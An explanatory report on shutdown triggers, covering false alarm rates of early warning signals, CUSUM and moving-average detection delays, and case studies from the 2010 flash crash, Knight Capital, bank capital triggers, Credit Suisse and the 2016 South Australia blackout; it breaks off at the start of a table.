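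The operator of a trigger also needs to know how often it will trip falsely. Boettiger and Hastings estimated this in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) for three data sets: a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas, and an Antarctic ice core. They fitted a stable model and a deteriorating model to each data set, then simulated 500 records from each model. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, rising variance detected 25% of the crashes in the simulated population, 5% in the water fleas and 5.4% in the ice core. In the last two cases, an alarm was about as likely in a stable system as in a deteriorating one.

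Lowering the threshold to catch 90% of crashes raised the false alarm rates to 49%, 81% and 93%. A method that compared the two models directly made no errors on the ice core, which had 121 readings. On the water fleas, which had 16 readings, it caught 34% of crashes at a 5% false alarm rate. The test conditions were favourable because the artificial records followed the same theory as the indicators.

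Even with a false alarm rate of 5% per test, a trigger that ran an independent test every week would trip falsely two or three times a year.

An orderly shutdown may take hours or days, so a trigger also requires a known lead time. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) write in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that the signals show that a system is approaching instability, but not precisely when it will get there. The rising variability that Guttal and colleagues found before stock market crashes has the same limitation.

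In one lake experiment, warning signals worked as a shutdown trigger. According to the University of Virginia, the environmental scientist Michael Pace and colleagues gradually added nutrients to a lake while monitoring an untreated lake nearby. They set the warning boundaries beforehand and stopped adding nutrients when the lake crossed them. The warnings came more than two weeks before the algal bloom, and algae growth declined quickly after the cut-off, while a large bloom formed in a third lake that kept receiving nutrients. However, one shutdown is too few to establish a false trip rate, and the researchers controlled both the source of the danger and how quickly it developed.

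## How long does a trigger take to notice a change?

A trigger's response time includes the time it takes to detect a change. Rules that combine many readings detect small changes soonest, while a simple threshold on each reading is usually faster for large jumps. With either kind of rule, reducing false trips slows detection.

### Three detection rules

Suppose a sensor's readings follow a bell curve around a normal level. The typical size of their scatter is the standard deviation, written σ, and about 95% of readings fall within 2σ of normal. When a fault shifts the average, the trigger has to distinguish that shift from ordinary scatter. The three standard rules for doing so come from industrial quality control.

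The simplest trigger is a fixed threshold, which sounds an alarm when a single reading is too far from normal, usually more than 3σ away. Engineers call it a Shewhart chart, after Walter Shewhart, who introduced it in 1924. It doesn't use earlier readings, so ten readings in a row at 2.9σ would not set it off.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of deviations. For each reading, it adds the deviation x (in standard deviations) to the total and subtracts a small allowance k. If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero:

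new total = max(0, old total + x − k)

While conditions are normal, the allowance k pulls the total back towards zero, but after an upward shift of more than k the total tends to climb. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a limit h. A second total does the same for downward shifts. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

The allowance comes from a more general version of the rule. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection* that each reading contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its likelihood after the change to its likelihood under normal conditions. For a bell curve that shifts by δ standard deviations, this equals δ(x − δ/2). The best allowance is therefore half the jump the designer most wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a jump of 1σ.

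A moving average smooths the readings before comparing them with a limit. The exponentially weighted version gives the newest reading a weight of λ and the previous average the rest:

new average = λx + (1 − λ) × old average

With λ = 0.25, the latest reading counts for 25% of the average, the one before it for 19% and the one before that for 14%. If λ = 1, only the latest reading counts and the rule is the same as a fixed threshold.

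*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) applies the moving average to a short simulated record whose mean rises by about 1σ after the tenth reading. The table shows the next six readings and a CUSUM total calculated from the same data.

| Readings since the shift | Deviation (σ) | CUSUM total (alarm at 5) | Moving average (alarm at 1.134) |
|---|---|---|---|
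| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 1.17 |

Both alarms sound at the sixth reading. A fixed threshold of 3.09σ never responds, because the largest deviation in the whole record is 2.6σ.

### Average delay for small and large jumps

Engineers compare detection rules by their average run length, the mean number of readings up to and including the one that sets off the alarm. It should be long under normal conditions, when every alarm is false, and short after a change, with a minimum of one reading.

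For a fixed limit, the average run length is one divided by the chance that a single reading crosses the limit. With a 3σ limit and no change, that chance is 0.27%, which gives a false alarm every 370 readings on average. After a jump of 1σ, a reading needs to be only 2σ above the new average to cross the limit. This happens 2.3% of the time, so the average delay is 44 readings. After a jump of 3σ, half of all readings cross the limit and the average delay is two readings.

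A trigger that averages 500 readings between false alarms can raise one much sooner. With a fixed threshold, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 readings is about 18%.

Lucas and Saccucci calculated average run lengths for all three rules at similar false alarm rates.

| Jump (σ) | Fixed threshold (3.09σ) | Moving average, λ = 0.25 | Moving average, λ = 0.1 | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
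| 0 (false alarms) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 48.2 | 31.3 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 54.6 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 7.26 | 3.61 | 4.36 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 2.26 | 2.87 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.73 | 2.19 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1.94 | 1.69 |

CUSUM detects a 1σ jump about five times as fast as the fixed threshold. The advantage disappears somewhere between 2.5σ and 3σ, and at 4σ CUSUM takes about two readings while the fixed threshold usually takes one. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistics software company JMP, shows the same pattern for the more common 3σ limit. Its delays for the fixed threshold are a little shorter (44 readings at 1σ and 2.0 at 3σ), partly because the 3σ limit gives more false alarms.

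CUSUM is slower on large jumps because one reading rarely raises its running total to the alarm level. If the total starts at zero, a single reading would have to be 5.5σ above normal to set off the alarm, compared with 3.09σ for the fixed threshold. This higher requirement also protects CUSUM against false alarms from stray readings.

*Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) found something similar for charts that track the ratio between two quantities. When the ratio rose by 1% to 5%, a moving average often cut the delay by 15% to 40%. When it rose by 10% or more, both the moving average and the fixed threshold signaled within one or two inspections.

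A designer who knows the size of the jump can tune the moving average to it. Lucas and Saccucci found that, at one false alarm per 500 readings, the best λ was 0.05 for a jump of 0.5σ, about 0.37 for 2σ and between 0.82 and 0.95 for 4σ. Past readings help less when the jump is larger. This tuning is difficult for a shutdown trigger because nobody knows in advance how large the next shock will be.

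### The limit on detection delay

No rule can be both very fast and almost free of false alarms. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, laid the foundation for this result. If ARL₀ is the average run length under normal conditions, the shortest achievable delay is roughly:

delay ≈ ln(ARL₀) ÷ information per reading

Information per reading, formally called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly a typical reading after the change indicates that the change has happened. For a bell curve that shifts by δ standard deviations, it equals δ²/2, so doubling the shift quadruples the information per reading.

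The result, as Veeravalli and Banerjee present it, assumes that readings are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. It applies to the worst case, in which the timing of the change and the readings before it delay detection the most. Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches the limit as false alarms become rarer, and later work proved that no rule with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. This holds only when CUSUM is tuned to the actual jump, which is why the version in the table can be slower than a fixed threshold at 4σ.

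Real triggers seldom meet all these assumptions. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proved a similar limit for cases where the distributions are not known exactly. The information per reading then depends on the normal condition that looks most like the changed one, so detection is slow if some harmless state produces nearly the same readings as the dangerous one.

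The formula is an approximation, and it can be fairly inaccurate at ordinary false alarm rates. The next table compares it with the best moving average for each jump, using Lucas and Saccucci's figures. The last two columns show the extra delay when false alarms drop from one in 500 readings to one in 5,000.

| Jump (σ) | Formula, ARL₀ = 500 | Best moving average | Extra readings, formula | Extra readings, actual |
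|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.7 | 28.7 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For small jumps, the formula gives a longer delay than the rule achieves, so it isn't a strict minimum at this false alarm rate. It leaves out terms that matter less as false alarms become rarer, and it describes the worst case, while the moving average here starts from its normal level. The formula is much better at predicting how much the delay grows when the rule is set to give fewer false alarms. That increase is modest for a well-tuned rule.

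For jumps above about 3.5σ, the formula fails in a different way, giving an impossible delay of less than one reading. The actual delay then depends mainly on how soon the next reading arrives. *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (Moustakides, 2014) gives the example of a 6.18σ jump with up to 1,000 readings between false alarms. In this case, the best possible CUSUM is identical to a fixed threshold, and its delay is at most 1.001 readings.

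Whether a jump counts as large also depends on how rare false alarms have to be. A shutdown trigger that takes a reading every second and averages one false alarm per 500 readings would trip falsely about every eight minutes, which is far too often. A fixed threshold would have to be about 5.5σ from normal to average one false trip a year. It would then take around 175 readings to detect a 3σ jump instead of two, while a CUSUM tuned to that jump would need four or five. A 7σ jump would still set off the fixed threshold almost at once.

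### Detection before a deadline

Average delay can be misleading when time is short. If a system can take only two readings before harm occurs, an alarm at the third is as useless as one at the thirtieth. The table shows how often two of the rules above would detect a 3σ jump by a given reading, assuming CUSUM starts from zero.

| Readings before harm | Fixed threshold (3.09σ) | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
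|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | under 1% |
| 2 | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 85% | 93% |

The fixed threshold has a mean delay of about two readings, but it misses a two-reading deadline 29% of the time. When three readings are available, CUSUM is safer even though its mean delay is longer.

Moustakides proved that if a trigger must detect a change on the first reading after it, a fixed threshold gives the best chance of detection for a given false alarm rate. Tajer and Heydari (2026) extended the analysis to longer deadlines in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*. When the chance of detection is averaged over the possible times of the change, the best rule combines evidence only from recent readings, in a window as long as the deadline, and its alarm threshold depends on those readings.

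Huang and Veeravalli (2025) also replace average delay with latency, which they define as the delay that a rule exceeds with no more than a chosen probability. They derive a lower limit on latency for monitoring that runs for a fixed period. For a shutdown trigger, latency seems more useful than average delay, because an operator can compare it directly with the available time.

### Averages, repeat readings and slow sampling

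A trigger that averages many readings can be slow to detect even a large jump. Suppose a trigger takes the mean of the last 100 readings and sounds an alarm when that mean is 1σ above normal. If the readings jump by 5σ, each new one raises the mean by 0.05σ, so the alarm comes after 20 readings. A threshold of 3.09σ on individual readings would detect the same jump on the first reading 97% of the time.

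A lower alarm level would shorten the delay. The mean of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of only 0.1σ, so an alarm at 0.31σ would still be about three standard deviations from normal, and a 5σ jump would set it off after seven readings. At the original alarm level, a brief shock can go undetected. A 5σ jump that lasts 15 readings raises the mean to only 0.75σ before conditions return to normal. The variance and autocorrelation used as early warning signals are also calculated over a window of readings, so they too take time to reflect a sudden change.

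An exponential average also takes longer to detect an upward jump if it is near its lower limit when the jump happens, because it has further to rise. For an average with λ = 0.133, Lucas and Saccucci found that this raised the mean delay for a 3σ jump from 2.6 readings to 4.2. CUSUM doesn't have this problem, because its total never falls below zero.

Some triggers wait for several abnormal readings before they act, to avoid tripping on one bad measurement. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, describes such "run tests" as a way to prevent false alarms. The delay is then at least the number of readings required. With a 3σ limit and a jump of 4σ, the average delay is 1.2 readings if the rule requires one reading over the limit, 2.6 if it requires two in a row, and 4.3 if it requires three.

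That comparison is slightly unfair, because requiring two crossings allows a lower limit at the same false alarm rate. With a limit of about 1.85σ, requiring two crossings in a row gives roughly one false alarm per 500 readings. This rule detects a 1σ jump in about 31 readings, compared with 55 for the single threshold, but takes 2.4 readings to detect a 3σ jump and just over two for a 4σ jump. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) similarly found that its rules beat a single threshold for jumps of up to 2.6σ. For very large changes, *Monitoring the Multivariate Coefficient of Variation using Run Rules Type Control Charts* (2020) found the single threshold more efficient.

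CUSUM already accumulates evidence, so there is less reason to add a run test to it. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) repeated an earlier comparison with corrected alarm limits and found no convincing reason to prefer the combination to ordinary CUSUM.

The delay in seconds or hours also depends on how often the trigger takes a reading. If readings are an hour apart, a fixed threshold of 3.09σ takes about 43 minutes on average to detect a 4σ jump, or 73 minutes if the jump comes just after a reading. A fast enough change can begin and end between readings. The compressor that heats by 40°C per minute goes from its alarm level to its design limit in one minute, so a sensor that reports every two minutes could miss the whole rise.

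Taking readings more often shortens the delay, even when the trigger is adjusted to keep the same rate of false alarms. Suppose a trigger takes one reading a minute and averages 500 readings between false alarms. If it switches to a reading every six seconds, it must average 5,000 readings between false alarms to have the same number per day. By Lucas and Saccucci's figures, the best moving average for detecting a 1σ jump would then need 15.2 readings instead of 10.2, but these would take about a minute and a half instead of ten minutes.

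This calculation assumes that each reading provides new evidence. Readings taken very close together often share the same error, so the real gain may be much smaller. Lucas and Saccucci note that in many chemical processes, extra samples reduce only the short-term part of the variation.

### Running two rules together

A trigger can combine a fixed threshold with a rule that accumulates deviations over time, such as CUSUM, and sound an alarm when either responds. Lucas described this design in *Combined Shewhart-CUSUM Quality Control Schemes* (1982). CUSUM detects small shifts, and the fixed threshold speeds up detection of large ones.

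Combining rules causes more false alarms, since each rule contributes its own. Adding an ordinary 3σ threshold to the CUSUM in the table would more than double the false alarm rate, from one in 465 readings to about one in 210. Lucas and Saccucci therefore recommend a wider threshold of 4σ to 4.5σ for a moving average with one false alarm in 500 readings.

Adding a 4σ threshold to CUSUM would raise the false alarm rate only slightly, from one in 465 readings to about one in 450. It would cut the average delay from 2.0 readings to about 1.6 for a 4σ jump, and from 1.7 to about 1.2 for a 5σ jump. This seems worthwhile for a trigger that has to deal with both gradual deterioration and sudden shocks, although the right threshold depends on how much harm a false trip would do.

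The combined design is a poor choice if the sensor sometimes produces wild readings, because a single one can set off the fixed threshold. For such sensors, Lucas and Saccucci describe a moving average that ignores a single reading beyond 4σ but sounds an alarm if the next one is also beyond it. The trigger then needs at least two readings to respond to a very large jump. They advise against using this design routinely and prefer that engineers fix the cause of the bad readings.

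Accumulating rules can also be slow after a restart, when the total is back at zero but the original fault may still be there. One remedy is to start the total halfway to its alarm limit. If conditions are normal, the total soon drifts back down. If the fault remains, the alarm comes sooner. For the CUSUM in the table, the average delay falls from 10.4 readings to 6.4 for a 1σ shift, and from 2.6 to 1.5 for a 3σ shift. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

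## What happened when triggers in markets and banks met sudden shocks?

Financial triggers have often missed sudden shocks because they were based on a measure that changed too late, or because nobody had tied a shutdown to the measure. The best-known apparent success, a five-second pause in futures trading in 2010, came when the crash was already under way.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Markets were already nervous after bad news about European debt. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the US futures regulator (CFTC), describes how one firm then used an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth over $4 billion.

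Schapiro (2010), who chaired the securities regulator (SEC), told the Senate that at 2:42 pm the Dow Jones share index was about 3.9% below the previous day's close, and that five minutes later it was down 9.16%.

Stock exchanges had a market-wide trigger for steep falls, with thresholds at 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow. On May 6, 2010, the index came within one percentage point of the first threshold. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that after 2:30 pm a 10% fall no longer stopped trading, and only a 20% fall would have done so. At the pace of that day's five-minute plunge, the Dow would have needed about ten more minutes to fall that far. The trigger was a late signal because its threshold was far beyond the level at which investors were already selling at heavy losses.

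The threshold was that high because of an earlier false trip. US exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow lost almost 23% in one day in October 1987. The halts were triggered only once before the flash crash, on 27 October 1997, when a 350-point fall stopped trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, prices quickly fell to the second threshold, which closed the market 30 minutes early. China's circuit breaker also closed the market in January 2016 after a first halt failed to calm it.

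The Dow fell only about 7% in total that day in 1997, and exchanges and regulators agreed that this had not justified closing early. In 1998 they raised the thresholds and removed the 10% halt for the last part of the day. These changes made unnecessary halts rarer, but they also left the market without a halt for a fall like the one in 2010.

Market-wide halts are now triggered when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20%. If a 7% threshold had applied to the Dow in 2010, and the index had fallen steadily between 2:42 and 2:47, trading would have stopped at about 2:45. The industry's MWCB Working Group reviewed the market-wide halts of March 2020 and concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. This supports using threshold triggers in a crisis that unfolds over days, as the pandemic sell-off did, but it is weaker evidence about a five-minute crash, where a 15-minute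 halt would last longer than the crash.

### The five-second pause

CME, the exchange where E-minis trade, had a faster trigger called Stop Logic. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. Stop Logic paused trading if the latest price would set off a chain of these orders that moved the E-mini more than six points.

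The regulators' preliminary report gives the sequence to the second for the futures, and Schapiro's testimony gives the low point of the Dow.

| Time (pm) | Event |
|---|---|
| about 2:32 | The large seller enters the market |
| 2:40 | The E-mini trades at 1,113 |
| 2:45:27 | It drops 12.75 points in half a second |
| 2:45:28 | Stop Logic pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at 1,056.75 and the price starts to recover |
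| 2:47 | The Dow reaches 9,872.57, down 9.16% |
| about 2:51 | The large seller finishes |

CME Group (2010) said the pause let traders enter and change orders, and that this ultimately led to the rally. The timing fits that account, because the market had been falling for about a quarter of an hour and turned at the moment trading resumed. The large seller's exit can't explain the turn, because that firm's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

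Still, nobody knows what the price would have done without the pause. The E-mini had fallen about 5% in five minutes with no comparable news, so bargain hunters might have arrived within seconds anyway. Part of the calm also came from the rule itself, because trading could resume only if the next trade would be within six points of the last one. Otherwise, the pause would have lasted another five seconds. This made a second plunge at the instant of reopening impossible, but it did not guarantee the recovery that followed.

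The pause may also have driven some traders away. CFTC staff learned from interviews that several accounts belonging to some of the most active traders stopped trading within seconds of it and stayed out for a while. Stop Logic had tripped 28 other times in CME's share-index futures since 2007. Comparing those occasions with similar falls without a pause would provide better evidence than one afternoon, but the regulators' list gives only the dates, contracts and times.

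The pause came too late or did too little for individual shares. A second liquidity crisis, in individual shares, occurred at about 2:45, according to FOW's summary of the regulators' final report. Around 14% of securities fell at least 10% below their 2:40 price, and some traded at one cent. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in a falling share, but other venues kept trading as normal. Some market participants told the regulators that orders went to those venues and pushed prices down further. Others thought the slowdown had brought in buyers, and the preliminary report does not settle the question.

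Exchanges later coordinated their trading pauses. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes a system in which each share has a moving price band. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. There were more than a thousand of these pauses on 24 August 2015.

An official advisory committee thought CME's five-second pause had worked well, but its members doubted it would be long enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A pause gives buyers time to notice that a price is wrong, which helps less if the price fell because of real bad news.

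### Did VPIN give warning of the crash?

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that a measure called VPIN (volume-synchronised probability of informed trading) could have warned of the crash before prices collapsed. VPIN is meant to show when trading has become dangerous for market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell throughout the day. If nearly all the orders they receive are sales, the sellers may know something the firms don't, in which case market makers who keep buying will lose money. They may then withdraw, leaving nobody to buy.

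The calculation starts by dividing trading into buckets of equal volume, each typically a fiftieth of an average day's volume. For the E-mini in spring 2010, that would be about 50,000 contracts. Buckets fill faster when trading is heavier, so the measure updates more often. Between 2:30 and 3:00 pm on 6 May, volume was about ten times what was usual for that half-hour, so a bucket would have filled about ten times as fast.

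The next step is to estimate how much of each bucket came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers. VPIN is the average imbalance over the last 50 buckets:

VPIN = average of |buys − sells| ÷ bucket volume

A bucket with 30,000 contracts bought and 20,000 sold has an imbalance of 0.2. An alarm sounds when VPIN is high compared with its past values, for example above 90% of them.

VPIN is an average over a long window, so one extreme reading changes it little. If all 50 buckets had an imbalance of 0.2 and the next consisted entirely of sales, VPIN would rise only to 0.216. It could warn of an imbalance that had been building for some time, but it is unlikely to warn of a single sudden order.

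strategy+business reports that Easley's team later calculated that VPIN had reached some of its highest levels in recent history an hour before the crash. Even an hour would have been ample time for an orderly response. Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN Under Ideal Trade Classification*, quote López de Prado telling the press that VPIN could have anticipated a high probability of such an event two hours ahead. He also said it would be "much more effective than a circuit breaker", which in his view acts only once the damage has spread.

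Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) recalculated VPIN and found that it reached its all-time high after the crash. By their calculation, a trigger set at that level would have fired after prices had already collapsed. They also found that VPIN predicted short-run volatility poorly, and that what predictive power it had came mainly from a mechanical link with trading intensity.

Such a link comes partly from how VPIN separates buying from selling. The version that Easley's team promoted infers the split from price changes over short intervals. If the price rises by two standard deviations, it counts about 98% of that interval's volume as buying, regardless of who started the trades. Large price moves therefore produce large imbalances automatically.

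Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that the criticism was incorrect. They wrote that they had neither advocated the method nor drawn the conclusions that Andersen and Bondarenko attacked. They also argued that independent research, and even some of the critics' own results, showed that VPIN worked.

The choice of method matters because different versions of VPIN follow volume and volatility to different degrees, as Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) accept in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*. They conclude that any test of VPIN must therefore allow for the volume and volatility that traders can already see. When they did this, VPIN added nothing to forecasts of volatility, and its readings before the crash were not unusually extreme.

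The critics' test is more relevant to a shutdown trigger. An exchange can already measure volume and volatility directly, without waiting for 50 buckets to fill, so a more complicated signal has to add information to those measures. The claim of an hour's warning also rests on a calculation made for a crash that had already happened. The same problem weakened much of the early evidence on ecological collapse. Settling the dispute would require fixing an alarm level in advance and counting every alarm over several years, including those not followed by a crash.

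### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, warning messages arrived at Knight Capital, a large American broker, almost an hour and a half before the trouble started, but nobody acted on them, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In the preceding days, Knight had installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, so it still held Power Peg, a program Knight no longer used. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Years earlier, Knight had moved the function that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a customer's order, and had never retested the program.

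From about 8:01 am, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server responded to 212 small customer orders by sending out millions of its own. In about 45 minutes Knight bought or sold more than 397 million shares, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

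The unwanted trades went into an account with a limit of $2 million. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. If these positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit within the first second. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on a person watching a screen, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

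Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, so the main problem was that the alarm was not connected to a shutdown. Staff were then slow to stop the trading. Knight had no procedure telling them when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers tried to find the fault while the server kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

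An automatic stop could have worked without a forecast or a very fast computer. If the unwanted positions had built up at a steady rate, a cut-off that took a minute would have left Knight with about $150 million of them instead of $6.65 billion. One of the firm's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns that stopped some strategies when losses passed a limit, but Knight had not applied the idea to the system that failed.

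The emails also support a gradual kind of trigger. The SEC found that the emails gave Knight an opportunity to fix the error before the market opened, and that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the error.

### Prompt corrective action for banks

Bank regulators use slower triggers, based on a bank's capital. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold everything and paid its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Since 1991, US law has required regulators to impose stricter measures as capital falls, under a system called prompt corrective action. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, gives the thresholds in force at the time.

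| Category | Total capital (share of risk-weighted assets) | Tier 1 capital (share of risk-weighted assets) | Tier 1 capital (share of average total assets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | under 8% | under 4% | under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | under 6% | under 3% | under 3% |

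Risk-weighted assets count risky loans more heavily than safe ones, and Tier 1 is the most dependable capital. A bank had to pass all three tests to be in one of the top two categories. The fifth category was for banks whose tangible equity was 2% of total assets or less, and regulators generally had to close these within 90 days.

The system was meant to limit the cost of failures to the fund that insures deposits. GAO found that 569 banks fell below the "adequate" level between the start of 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without ever crossing a threshold. At the end of the period, only 30 of the 569 were still open, adequately capitalised and off the regulators' list of problem banks.

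All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that had not triggered the system. After GAO accounted for differences in the banks' financial condition, the triggers appeared to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, but this effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

In most of these cases, the signal came late. Bad loans reduce capital only when a bank recognises the losses, usually some time after the loans get into trouble. GAO (2007) had already described capital as a lagging indicator. Banks also report their figures quarterly, and nearly half of the 270 failed after no more than two quarters below the threshold. The capital ratios gave no signal for the 25 banks that never crossed a threshold. Regulators told GAO that banks with sudden shortages of cash often failed this way.

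Other measures gave one to two years' warning, which is some of the best evidence for gradual triggers in finance. GAO tested several financial ratios that researchers had identified in the 1990s, including the share of loans on which borrowers had fallen behind. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised the estimated chance of failure within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. In early 2008, the average failure risk in GAO's model was about 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the system, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

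A 20% risk is high enough to justify an inspection or limits on new lending, but probably not a closure, because four out of five banks at that level would survive the year if the estimate is accurate. GAO therefore recommended that regulators consider additional triggers for early action, and acknowledged that regulators would have to weigh false alarms against missed failures.

Better indicators alone would not have been enough. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulatory watch list, for over a year on average, but in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or crossed a capital threshold. As at Knight, people received a warning but were not obliged to act on it.

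### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 while its capital ratios still put it in the top regulatory category. It had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules allowed the bank to leave most of this loss out of its capital ratios as long as it did not sell the bonds.

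On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. The next day, depositors withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed it that morning. A trigger that relied on quarterly reports and allowed up to 90 days for closure could not have responded to a run that fast, and the bank's capital ratios had not activated it anyway.

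The weakness behind the sudden run had grown for more than a year. By the end of 2022, the bonds that the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, almost as much as its entire equity. Federal Reserve supervisors also had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. A capital trigger that counted the losses on the bonds could have forced the bank to raise money months earlier. That could have made it better able to survive a run, although the trigger would not have predicted the day of the run.

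### Credit Suisse's bonds

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, had issued bonds with a trigger in their contracts. If the bank's core capital fell below a set share of its risk-weighted assets, 7% for many of the bonds, the bank would no longer owe the money. The trigger was meant to provide fresh capital automatically in a crisis.

The trigger never fired, even as the bank collapsed. At the end of 2022 the capital ratio was about 14%, twice the threshold, even though clients had moved more than 100 billion francs out of the bank in the preceding three months. The ratio didn't measure the bank's loss of cash or of its customers' confidence.

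On 19 March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. The regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of the bonds. It relied on a separate clause covering extraordinary government support, and on an emergency decree that the government had issued the same day. Officials could therefore act even though the automatic trigger had not been reached, but their decision was open to challenge in a way that a breach of the 7% threshold would not have been. In October 2025 a Swiss federal court ruled the write-off unlawful, partly because the bank had still met its capital requirements at the time. FINMA said it would appeal.

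## What happened in power grids, reactors and railways?

Physical triggers often act within seconds, and most of those in the four cases below worked as designed. Some were still too slow for the danger, and in two cases the emergency action made it worse.

### South Australia, 28 September 2016

Australia's grid runs at 50 hertz, and its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Below 47 hertz, generators may disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage. Grids therefore have a trigger called under-frequency load shedding, which cuts off some customers to keep supply going for the rest. This happened in Britain in August 2019.

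South Australia's load shedding disconnects customers in stages, so that a small shortage affects fewer people. According to *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the report on the blackout by the market operator, AEMO, the first blocks of customers lose power when the frequency drops below 49 hertz. More blocks follow at lower frequencies, and all of them should be disconnected by the time the frequency falls to 47.5 hertz. Each block takes 150 to 250 milliseconds to disconnect, because a relay has to measure the frequency and a circuit breaker has to open.

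That afternoon, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines, and the short circuits caused six voltage dips in about 90 seconds. Wind turbines kept running through the early dips, but many had a protective setting that limited how many dips they would ride through within two minutes. Nobody had told AEMO about this limit. As turbines reached it, nine wind farms cut their output by a total of 456 megawatts (MW) in less than seven seconds.

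Extra power flowed in from the neighbouring state of Victoria to fill the gap. The two grids' alternating currents stopped rising and falling together, and relays correctly cut the link to prevent damage. South Australia instantly lost about 900 MW, roughly half the power it was using.

The frequency then fell at around 6 hertz per second, from 49 to 47 hertz in a third of a second. With a delay of 150 to 250 milliseconds, a block with a set point of 48 hertz would therefore disconnect between 47.1 and 46.5 hertz, when generators were already shutting down. AEMO found that relays covering about 930 MW had probably started to respond, but most did not operate in time. The main gas generators disconnected half a second after the link, and all 850,000 customers lost power.

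The same scheme had coped with similar shocks in 1999, 2004 and 2005. The difference in 2016 was that fewer heavy generators were spinning. Their stored energy, called inertia, slows any change in frequency. A standard approximation for a 50-hertz grid is:

initial fall in hertz per second = 50 × lost power ÷ (2 × stored energy)

The table applies it to AEMO's figures for the four events, using the peak flow on the link as the lost power.

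| Year | Generation lost first (MW) | Peak flow on the link (MW) | Stored energy (MW-seconds) | Calculated fall (hertz per second) | Load shedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
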